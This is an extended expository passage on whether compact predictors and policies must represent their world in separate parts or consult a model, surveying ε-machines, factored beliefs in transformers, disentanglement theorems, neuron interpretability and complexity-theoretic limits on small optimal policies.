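Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since 1989, merges histories for the purpose of prediction. A predictor receives a random sequence of observations and has to give the exact probabilities of everything that might follow. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every future. Each class of equivalent pasts is called a causal state, and the machine built from these states is the ε-machine. Fair coin flips need only one causal state, since the past makes no difference. A pattern that repeats every five steps needs five.

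The ε-machine is the smallest predictor, both in its number of states and in the entropy of its state. But it isn't always the smallest machine that can generate the sequence, as Löhr and Ay (2009) emphasize in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*. A generator can be much smaller if its state doesn't have to be a function of the past.

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, discuss Löhr's example of a coin whose result differs from the previous one 45 percent of the time. To predict the next result, an observer has to remember the last one. The ε-machine therefore has two equally likely states and needs one bit of memory, even though the coin is almost fair.

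Another way to generate the same sequence is to toss a fair coin 90 percent of the time and repeat the last result the other 10 percent. A fresh toss changes the result half the time, which gives the required 45 percent. Löhr's machine does this with three states, "toss", "repeat heads" and "repeat tails". It spends 90 percent of its time in the first and 5 percent in each of the others, so the entropy of its state is 0.57 bits. It has more states than the ε-machine but lower entropy, because it spends most of its time in one state. Ruebeck and colleagues prove that the generator with the lowest entropy for such a coin has two states, and that its entropy is lower than that of both Löhr's machine and the ε-machine.

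An observer can't use Löhr's machine to save memory when predicting, because heads might come from a fresh toss or a repeat. The best the observer can do is track the probability of each state. After heads, the machine is about to toss with probability 90 percent and to repeat heads with probability 10 percent. After tails, it is about to toss with probability 90 percent and to repeat tails with probability 10 percent. The observer has to remember which of these two distributions applies, which again takes one bit. Researchers have looked for state probabilities like these inside transformers, the networks behind most language models.

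The difference can even be infinite. Löhr (2010), in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, describes a machine with two states, 0 and 1. In one version, it outputs the label of its current state 80 percent of the time and stays there. Otherwise it outputs the other label and picks its next state by tossing a fair coin. The machine needs one bit of memory, but an observer has to infer its state from the outputs. If both states are equally likely at the start, the probability that the machine is in state 1 is about 99 percent after the outputs 1, 1 and about 65 percent after 0, 1. Earlier outputs still affect this probability, however long the history, and Löhr proves that the process has uncountably many causal states. An exact predictor would need infinite memory, although one that tolerated a small average error would need only a finite number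 of recent outputs.

Which machine is smallest therefore depends on which machines are allowed. Löhr proves that the ε-machine is minimal among machines whose state is a function of the past. When there are only countably many possible outputs, it is also minimal among machines whose next state depends only on the present state and the output. Outside those classes there may be no single standard smallest machine. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) describes the search for a canonical smaller machine as unsolved. Similarly, if an automaton that accepts strings may follow several transitions at once, there can be several smallest automata with different structures.

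The smaller generators have drawbacks as predictors. Löhr notes that they may be unable to update their memory as new observations arrive. Running a generator repeatedly from one stored state can also give the wrong probabilities, because the correct ones require drawing a new state for each run.

A policy that only has to act might not need to predict. Ruebeck and colleagues imagine a mouse that flees from a fox along a path that is hard to predict. For the paths they analyse, the mouse can need less memory to generate its path than the fox needs to predict it, and the difference is greatest when the path is almost completely random.

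## When a compact policy splits the world into parts

On the hidden board with 20 lights, the smallest policy for detecting darkness needs 1,048,576 states, but a short program can implement it with one bit per light. The argument from compactness relies on savings like this for its fifth step, which is that a small policy must represent its world in parts. The saving is just as large when the policy is uncertain about its world. But a policy can also stay small while mixing the parts together.

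### What separate tracking saves

Suppose a world has *N* hidden parts, each in one of *d* states, and a policy tracks how probable the states are. Tracking one part takes *d* − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Tracking all the parts separately therefore takes *N*(*d* − 1) numbers. Tracking them jointly takes *d*^*N* − 1 numbers, because the policy needs a probability for every combination of states. For 20 lights, each on or off, separate tracking takes 20 numbers and joint tracking takes 1,048,575.

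But separate tracking can lose information. Suppose the three-light board in the other room starts with all its lights off, and switch 1 toggles lights 1 and 2. If the policy learns that someone has pressed switch 1, it can update each light separately. If it knows only that someone tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, separate tracking gives each of the two lights a 50 percent chance of being on. The policy then assigns a 25 percent chance to light 1 being on and light 2 being off, which is impossible because the two lights always change together. If it later saw light 1, it would fail to infer the state of light 2.

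Separate tracking loses nothing if the parts are independent given what the policy observes. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, state this condition precisely. Let *T*⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix that updates the joint belief after observation *x*. The condition is that this matrix splits into one matrix for each part:

*T*⁽ˣ⁾ = *T*₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ *T*₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ *T*ₙ⁽ˣ⁾

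The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which builds a joint matrix from separate ones. When the condition holds and the policy starts with independent beliefs about the parts, each observation updates each belief separately, so the beliefs stay independent. The parts may still influence one another, but only through something the policy observes. A visible press on switch 1 satisfies the condition even though it changes two lights at once, while a hidden press violates it.

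### Mixing the parts is free

Even when the condition holds, a limit on size doesn't force a policy to represent the parts separately. Five independent parts with three states each take 10 numbers to track separately and 242 to track jointly. A tight limit rules out storing the 242. But the policy could replace the first two of its 10 numbers with their sum and difference and still have 10 numbers with the same information. Any invertible mixture of the 10 would also preserve the information.

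The switchboard's stored inverse is compact in this way. The program receives the lights as separate bits, but on a board with 20 lights, a single row of its stored matrix usually combines many of them.

It isn't always clear what counts as a part, either. A policy for the hidden board could store one bit for each switch, recording whether people have pressed it an odd number of times. This takes as much memory as storing one bit for each light, but each bit now describes one switch and mixes information about several lights. A limit on description length might favour one version, since the programs differ, but which one depends on the task. Recording switches makes updates simpler, because each press flips one bit instead of two or three. Recording lights makes it simpler to ring a bell when light 1 is on.

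### Five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues tested which form neural networks adopt. They ran five random processes side by side. Three were machines that had three hidden states and output one of three symbols at each step. The other two output one of four symbols. No machine with finitely many hidden states can generate those two exactly, but an observer needs only two numbers to track each of the five processes.

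The researchers turned each combination of five symbols into a single token, the unit of input for a language model. That gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence, for a vocabulary of 433. The tokens were arbitrary labels that did not indicate which combinations had symbols in common. The researchers then trained small transformers to predict the next token.

A transformer represents each position in a sequence as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the network's width. The main experiments used a width of 120, too narrow for the 242 dimensions of the joint form. Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions a network used by counting the directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in its last layer. By this measure, the joint form would need about 135 directions and the factored form 10. The network used about 100 before training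 and 11 afterwards.

Several other measurements fit the factored form:

- A linear formula could read the right beliefs about each of the five processes from the network's activations.
- When the researchers varied one process at a time, the five resulting sets of directions had 14 dimensions in total and 12 when pooled. They therefore overlapped only slightly.
- The table that converts tokens into lists of numbers had about 12 significant directions. That is the number needed to represent the five symbols separately, with two directions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

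The most important result for the argument from compactness is that a wider network, with a width of 480, still learned the factored form even though it had ample room for all 242 dimensions. The training also included no penalty for large weights. So a shortage of space can't explain why these networks split their world into parts, and the explanation has to be how training works on this kind of network.

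In another experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process changed the rules of the next. The tokens revealed every symbol, so the condition for separate tracking still held, and the network again needed about 10 dimensions.

Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some tokens at random. An observer can't tell the replacements, which carry no information about the five processes, from genuine tokens, which carry information about all of them. Its beliefs about the processes therefore become linked, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. At every noise level tested, from 0.1 to 50 percent, the network's representation first fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, it stayed close to that form. With more noise, it slowly gained dimensions and the network's predictions improved,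 though even at 50 percent the final representation looked more like the factored one than the joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. The noise experiments support this, but the separate beliefs may be the easiest part of the problem, which training would learn first even without such a bias. The way transformers produce their outputs could also encourage factoring. A transformer computes a score for each token, which training treats as the logarithm of a probability. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A network that tracks the processes separately only has to add their contributions.

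Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, showed a weaker form of the effect. A simple recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions at width 32 and about 16 at width 64. At width 256, which leaves room for the joint form, the network still came closer to the factored form. Shai and colleagues leave open why the architectures differ.

They also expect the largest language models to be under extreme pressure to factor, since no network is wide enough to track everything in its training data jointly. This argument from compactness is a good reason to expect that such models don't use the joint form, but they could still mix the parts. The experiments are better evidence on whether networks mix the parts, though they used small networks and data that the researchers had built out of parts. The networks also only made predictions, so the results don't show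 that a policy would use such parts to choose its actions.

### Many questions about one hidden point

Having many different tasks might separate the parts even if a limit on size doesn't. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their world is a hidden point with *D* coordinates, such as the amounts of food and water available. An agent receives a series of noisy observations of the point. These may also be distorted in a complicated way, but the distortion never makes two points look the same. The agent has to answer several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of some flat boundary the point is on.

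The theorem makes these assumptions:

- For every question, the agent gives exactly the right probability of "yes", given its observations.
- There are at least *D* questions, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to span the whole space.
- The observations contain some noise.

It follows that the agent's internal state must encode the best estimate of all *D* coordinates. The proof works by turning confidence into distance. If the estimate lies at a distance *r* on the "yes" side of a boundary, then after *t* observations with noise σ the right probability of "yes" is

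Φ(*r*√*t* / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.4 and *t* = 16, for example, a confidence of 84 percent means that the estimate is 0.1 from the boundary. In two dimensions, the distances from two boundaries that aren't parallel are enough to locate the point. Noise is essential because without it every answer would be a certain yes or no, which reveals the side but not the distance.

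This part of the theorem resembles the extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues and has the same limit. Anyone can calculate the coordinates from the agent's answers, so the result holds for an agent of any size, even one that is an enormous table of correct probabilities.

Vafidis and colleagues go further by assuming that the agent computes its answers with a sigmoid, a standard S-shaped function. The coordinates are then approximately a linear function of the agent's state. If the boundaries are random and the questions far outnumber the coordinates, the directions that encode different coordinates are also perpendicular. These results describe the agent's internal form, but they depend on the shape of the output layer and apply to the state that feeds directly into it.

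The theorem also doesn't determine a unique set of parts. If a network represents food and water along perpendicular directions of equal scale, it also represents "food plus water" and "food minus water" along perpendicular directions, so we can't tell from the geometry which pair are the real parts.

In experiments with two coordinates, recurrent networks learned linear representations once there were at least as many tasks as coordinates, and perpendicular ones with more tasks. Transformers needed fewer tasks to learn perpendicular ones. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), an earlier study using images of simple objects, found a more modest effect. Training on several tasks helped networks separate properties such as shape and colour, but the separation was far from complete. On a standard measure of this separation, networks with several tasks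 and a separate output for each averaged between 0.36 and 0.59 across three sets of images, while networks with one task averaged between 0.21 and 0.31.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) start from a different kind of breadth, the ability to recognize familiar parts in new combinations. They set three requirements for it, which they call divisibility, transferability and stability. They prove that, under standard training, a network that meets all three must represent an input as a sum of components, one for each concept, and that the components for different concepts must be perpendicular. The representation of a red square would then be a "red" component plus a "square" component, and replacing "square" with "circle" would give the representation of a red circle.

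They found only part of this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of image models. The models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. That fits the theorem, although a correlation can't show which produced the other. According to the theorem, a demanding kind of generalization requires separate parts, but a small policy might not generalize that way.

### Neurons that save energy

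Brains have to economize on energy as well as size, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, show how saving energy while keeping firing rates non-negative can favour splitting a representation into separate parts. Their first theorem concerns independent factors that vary around zero between −*a* and *a*, all with the same variance. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, and it can't be negative. The total variance across the neurons is fixed, so the network can't save energy by going silent.

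The constant must be large enough to keep the neuron's activity from falling below zero when every factor takes its worst value, and mixing factors makes the required constant larger. If two factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron that carries just one of them needs a constant of 1. A neuron that carries 0.8 of the first minus 0.6 of the second has the same variance but needs a constant of 1.4. If energy is the average squared activity, the first neuron uses 1.33 units and the second uses 2.29. Energy use is therefore lowest when no neuron responds to more than one factor.

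A second theorem extends this to networks that receive mixtures of the factors and have to reconstruct them. Whittington and colleagues later corrected the published theorem after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. The conclusion is false without the assumption that activity is a linear function of the factors.

Their counterexample uses four neurons to encode two factors. One neuron's activity is proportional to the sum of the factors when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same when the sum is negative. The other two respond to the difference between the factors in the same way. Every neuron mixes both factors, but none needs a constant, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Whittington and colleagues prove that no code with the same limit on its output weights uses less energy. Replacing the sum and difference with the two factors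 gives a code that keeps the factors in separate neurons and uses exactly the same energy. So in this example, minimising energy doesn't determine whether neurons mix the factors or separate them.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained such networks under these constraints and found that single neurons came to respond mainly to single factors, at least in the later layers. They also modelled a rodent tracking its location and nearby objects. When the objects moved between trials, the network developed separate groups of cells for location and objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location cells shifted their patterns towards the objects. A network gains little by separating parts that never vary independently.

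A network that uses little energy also need not be small. Replacing one neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the output weight, leaves the energy unchanged, so Whittington and colleagues' theorems put no limit on the number of neurons.

### One picture, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that better-performing networks must have better internal representations. They suspect that ordinary training often produces a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means the network implements one concept several times in disconnected pieces, for example with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the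 foliage behind it.

Their experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each hidden neuron's responses to all the pixels also form a picture, which let the researchers see how the network built up its output.

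One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online project in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in the standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained another network to draw the same skull, using the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

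Although the outputs matched, the Picbreeder network came close to having one mechanism for each feature of the picture, while the trained network was fractured and entangled internally. Adjusting the Picbreeder network's weights was also a far better way to vary the picture's underlying concepts than adjusting the trained network's.

This is strong evidence that very different internal structures can produce the same behaviour, but weaker evidence about large models. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain, and they don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect or that other methods avoid it. The trained network also had to reproduce only one fixed picture, so its task didn't reward being able to vary the parts.

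A strict limit on description length works against fracture, because a fractured program repeats itself. Entanglement needn't take any extra space, as the stored inverse shows. If training produces both, a tighter limit might remove the repetition but leave the entanglement.

Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. The two experiments don't directly conflict, because the hidden parts in Shai and colleagues' data appeared in a vast number of combinations, whereas the skull is a single target. The perpendicular directions in Shai and colleagues' transformers are good evidence against entanglement in those networks. They are weaker evidence against fracture, because several duplicate mechanisms could write their results along the same few directions.

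### Single neurons in language models

Single neurons in neural networks often respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, the same neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, limiting a network's size could make it less likely to separate into parts, at least at the level of neurons.

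Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which revisits InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the original evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If the mixing went away while the size stayed the same, a shortage of neurons was probably not its main cause.

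Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, when he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis, but other recent work supports parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features that sparse autoencoders find. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

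In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested sparsity in a language model that sends each token through only some of its components. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those components and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) then repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so a larger model's predictions involve many more of them, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

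In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only at what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

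A neuron can have a single job without corresponding to a single part of the world. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1, an open language model, adds the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Evangelist. The neuron's output is consistent, but the program and the evangelist share only a name.

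## Small worlds that have no small policy

On the switchboard, the last step of the argument from compactness fails because the inverse matrix gives the right presses directly and is small enough to store. In other worlds, the rules may fit on a page while the right actions have no short direct form. A small policy can't store those actions in any encoding, so it has to work them out when it acts, most obviously by consulting the rules. Complexity theorists have shown that such worlds exist, given assumptions that most of them accept.

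### A world with short rules

These worlds are factored decision processes. A decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It is factored if each state is a list of variables and the next value of each variable depends on only a few others. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, give the example of an administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at each step. A working computer has a 95 percent chance of still working at the next step if the computer before it in the ring works, and a 47.5 percent chance if that computer has failed. Two more probabilities cover computers that have already failed, and a rebooted computer always works. For 40 computers, 160 numbers are enough to determine all the transition probabilities, while a full list of them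 would have about 5 × 10²⁵ entries.

A policy for this ring must choose among 41 actions in about a trillion states. The usual exact methods calculate the value of every state, meaning the total reward the best policy can expect from there, so they soon become impractical. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value with a sum of small functions, each depending on only a few variables, and report results for problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. The resulting policy can be compact and can use a model to predict the next step for each action, then take the action with the best combination of reward and predicted value. But a good approximation of this kind is not guaranteed to exist in every factored world.

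### A game against a verifier

In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002), Allender, Arora and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, some factored worlds have no small optimal policy. Earlier research had shown that an optimal policy is hard to compute from a factored description, but a small one might still have existed, because short answers can be hard to find. For example, a way of colouring a large map with three colours takes little space to write down, even if it took a long search to find.

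Their worlds are based on a game between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing power but can toss coins to choose its questions. For example, if the statement is that a map can be coloured with three colours, the verifier might pick two neighbouring countries at random and ask for their colours, which must differ and agree with earlier answers. Some strategy always convinces the verifier if the statement is true, but if it is false, no strategy has more than a 2⁻ᵐ chance of success, where *m* is the length of the statement in bits.

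Around 1990, Lund and colleagues and Shamir proved that such a game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Allender and colleagues turn the game into a world in which the policy plays the prover. The state is a complete record of the verifier's memory and internal condition, written as *n* bits. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and three kinds of step:

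- When it is the prover's turn, the action is the bit that the prover sends.
- When the verifier tosses a coin, the result is random whatever the action.
- When the verifier calculates, the next state follows automatically.

The verifier is a Turing machine, which changes its memory in only one place at a time, so each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current one. This makes the world factored. A policy is rewarded only when the verifier accepts, so its expected reward is the probability that the verifier accepts.

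The theorem's assumption is that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve when there may be a different circuit for each input length. Under this assumption, for any polynomials *s* and *a*, there are infinitely many *n* for which no circuit of size *s*(*n*) earns more than 1/*a*(*n*) of the best possible reward from every starting position. The proof is short:

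1. Suppose a small circuit always earned at least 1/*a* of the best possible reward.
2. To find out whether a statement is true, we could let the circuit play the prover in *a* games and answer "true" if the verifier accepts in any of them.
3. If the statement is true, a perfect prover always wins, so the circuit wins each game with a probability of at least 1/*a*. The chance that it loses all *a* games is at most (1 − 1/*a*)ᵃ, which is less than 37 percent.
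4. If the statement is false, the chance that it wins any game is at most *a*/2ᵐ. For 100 games and a statement of 50 bits, that is less than one in ten trillion.
5. The whole test fits in a circuit of polynomial size, and a standard method removes the need for coin tosses. Polynomial-size circuits could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, which contradicts the assumption.

Allender and colleagues add that the game can be chosen so that every small circuit does badly in a substantial fraction of states, though doing badly from a single starting position would be enough to make the theorem true. Under a stronger assumption, small circuits can't come within an exponential factor of the optimum.

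### Betting on a formula

Paolo Liberatore reached a similar result independently. His version, given in full in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011), uses logical formulas. A formula has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₂ is false or *x*₅ is true". It is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true.

The world generates a random formula with n variables. The policy bets on whether the formula is satisfiable, and the world then sets each variable to true or false by a coin toss. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always earns a reward of 2. A bet on "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't. With three variables there are eight possible assignments. If exactly one of them satisfies the formula, a bet on "satisfiable" earns 16 one time in eight and 1 otherwise,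 for an average of 2.875. If none does, it always earns 1.

The best bet is therefore "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If every succinctly described world had an optimal policy of polynomial size, polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists think this is unlikely.

This result concerns only perfect policies. A policy that always bets on "satisfiable" takes almost no space and earns at least half of the best possible reward for every formula. The theorem of Allender and colleagues is much stronger, because it rules out small policies that are even remotely competitive. It also rests on a safer assumption, that PSPACE isn't contained in P/poly. This must be true if NP isn't contained in P/poly, because every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

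### The assumptions after 2026

AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory in late 2026, but they left both assumptions open. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. These proofs concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and they don't imply either assumption about ordinary logic circuits.

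Aaronson also mentions that the two companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a formula with *n* variables is satisfiable takes time exponential in *n*. Because the hypothesis is false, the optimal policy in Liberatore's betting world grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every fixed *c* above zero. His theorem requires only that the policy grow faster than any polynomial, which is still possible.

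Liberatore's assumption is unproved. It would imply P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in early December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish the assumption, because there might be a small circuit for each input length even if no single efficient program worked for all of them.

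### Hard to evaluate, easy to act in

Some related theorems imply less about policies than they seem to. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares a world's rules with the values of its states. Its simplest example, the parity process, is a row of *n* lights. Each action names two lights and flips both, or changes nothing if it names the same light twice. The policy earns a reward whenever all the lights are off.

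In this switchboard, every pair of lights has a switch that flips both, so no action changes whether the number of lit lights is odd or even. The policy can turn every light off only if that number starts out even, so any circuit that computes a state's value can also be used to determine whether the number is odd or even. In 1984, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that no shallow circuit can do this, where "shallow" means polynomial size and a fixed number of layers, with any number of inputs per gate. A shallow circuit can compute the world's rules, because a light's next state depends only on its present state and the two numbers in the action. The proof of this gap between rules and values relies on no unproved assumption.

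But the optimal policy simply flips the first and last lit lights. If lights 2, 3, 5 and 8 are on, it flips 2 and 8, then 3 and 5. No policy could be faster, since an action can turn off at most two lights. If an odd number of lights are on, one will stay on, but no policy could turn it off. A shallow circuit can find the first lit light by checking which one has no lit lights before it, and the last by checking which has none after it. It doesn't count the lights or predict anything. So a world's optimal policy can be easy to compute even when its value function is hard to compute.

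Zhu and colleagues extend their result to a broader class, the majority processes. In the basic version, a pointer moves along a row of lights. At each step the policy either flips the light at the pointer or moves the pointer on, and it earns a reward once the row shows a target pattern and the pointer has reached the end. The value depends on how many lights differ from the target, and a shallow circuit can't count them. The policy only has to check the light at the pointer, flip it if it is wrong, and otherwise move on.

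In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong construct a larger gap of the same kind. Their state contains the diagram of a logic circuit and the gate outputs calculated so far. Each action evaluates one gate, and the policy earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy only has to evaluate gates whose inputs are ready, but computing the value in advance requires predicting the final output. That prediction problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest that efficient programs can solve, and researchers doubt that any shallow circuit can solve it.

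Feng and Zhong also point out that the gap in the majority processes disappears for neural networks. A neuron adds up its inputs, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do the counting that a shallow logic circuit can't.

### Hard to act in, by some measures

Other results do concern policies. Feng and Zhong describe a second world in which the state contains a formula. The policy can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and earn 1 if they satisfy the formula. A shallow circuit can implement the rules, but choosing the right first action requires deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete. Always giving up still earns at least half of the best possible reward, as a trivial policy does in Liberatore's world.

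Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that also covers approximately optimal policies. In their environment, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 drops the first digit after the point and shifts the others one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where *H* is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. At each step the policy receives a reward if the first digit is 1, and a small penalty if it takes action 1.

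When *H* = 4 and the state is 0.10110, action 0 gives 0.0110 and action 1 gives 0.0111, which has another 1 that will later reach the front. The optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit *H* + 1 is 0. This policy's graph switches between 0 and 1 so often that it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ linear pieces, although the graph of each action's effect has at most three. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning 92 percent of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't produce that many.

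Yet the policy depends on only one digit. For *H* = 10 it has 2,048 linear pieces, but "take action 1 if the eleventh digit is 0" describes it completely. The hardness comes from measuring size in linear pieces, so it doesn't apply to description length or to circuits that receive the digits as separate bits.

If a policy plans *k* steps ahead using the rules, the value function it uses at the end of those steps can have 2ᵏ times fewer pieces. But a planner that tries every sequence of actions takes about 2ᵏ times as long to run.

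To see whether such worlds are common, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random ones whose rules had at most four pieces. In 8.6 percent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated worlds with a second method, designed to make the effect more likely, 68.7 percent had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one world where the optimal policy had 765 pieces, a standard model-free method did not come close to the best reward, even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training runs. Looking three steps ahead with learned rules was enough to come close.

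On more realistic tasks, however, Dong and colleagues found that planning improved performance on a simulated humanoid robot but helped little on simpler robots. They also found no realistic task whose value function was too complicated for a large enough network. They suggest that the number of neurons may be the wrong measure.

Feng and Zhong propose a general hierarchy in which a world's rules are easiest to represent, the optimal policy is harder and the value function is hardest. They accept exceptions, such as a world with complicated rules and no rewards, but say these may be atypical and pathological. But ordinary exceptions are easy to find. For example, a thermostat's two-state policy is far simpler than the weather and air currents that affect the room. Dong and colleagues make the general point that part of a world can be arbitrarily complicated without affecting the reward.

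### Storage, gates and time

The theorem of Allender and colleagues shows that every small circuit fails in these worlds, even one that contains the verifier's complete rules. Those rules take few gates, but a small circuit has too few left to compute their consequences. The theorem doesn't show that a small circuit must use a model. If "small" means few gates, the argument from compactness doesn't apply here, because no policy is both small and competent.

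If "small" means having a short description, a small competent policy does exist. A program can store the rules and, for each possible action, follow the game to the end, averaging over the coin tosses and assuming the best choice at each later turn. This program has a consulted model. It uses little memory because it only has to keep track of the current line of play, but it takes an absurdly long time to act, since a game with 300 choices and coin tosses can have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, lines of play.

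A program with a short description can also do all its planning before the first decision. At start-up, it works out the best action in every state, writes the answers into a table and deletes the rules. After that, it only looks things up. It ends up with a giant lookup table like McDermott's, but its description is still short because working memory doesn't count towards it. A limit on description length alone therefore can't show that a policy consults a model when it acts.

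Limiting working memory as well rules out the table. Liberatore's theorem covers this case because it allows unlimited time for preparation. Under his assumption, no method of preparing data can, for every such world, keep the data to polynomial size and let a program find the best action in polynomial time. The same follows for approximately optimal policies in the worlds of Allender and colleagues, because a program and its stored data can be turned into a circuit. The circuit has polynomial size if the program, the data and the time per decision are all polynomial. A competent policy with little code and little memory must therefore do a very long calculation for some decisions, however thoroughly it prepared.

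This is as close as these theorems come to proving that a policy must have a consulted model. They fall short because the long calculation doesn't have to predict what actions will do. In Liberatore's world, a program could look for a logical contradiction among the clauses without considering how any coin might land. In the games of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir, a successful prover answers questions with the coefficients of polynomials, which it obtains by adding up exponentially many terms. It needs the original statement and the questions so far, but it doesn't have to simulate the verifier. A programmer who didn't know this mathematics would probably have to write a prover that searches through the verifier's possible moves, but the game itself doesn't require that search.

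### A thousand lights

On the switchboard with 20 lights, storing the wiring instead of the inverse matrix saved too few bits to settle which program is shorter. At *n* = 1,000 the saving is much larger. There are about 166 million ways to choose three lights out of 1,000, so each switch takes a little over 27 bits to store and the whole board takes about 27,300. Storing the inverse entry by entry takes a million bits. Even if the solver needs a few thousand bits of code, the wiring program is about 30 times shorter.

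It also does far more computation. Solving 1,000 equations by elimination takes roughly 330 million one-bit operations, while multiplying by the stored inverse takes at most a million. A third program stores the wiring, computes the inverse once when it starts, and then reuses it.

| Program | Stored data | Work at start-up | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse matrix | 1,000,000 bits | None | Up to 1 million operations |
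| Wiring and solver | About 27,300 bits | None | About 330 million operations |
| Wiring, inverted at start-up | About 27,300 bits | About 1 billion operations | Up to 1 million operations |

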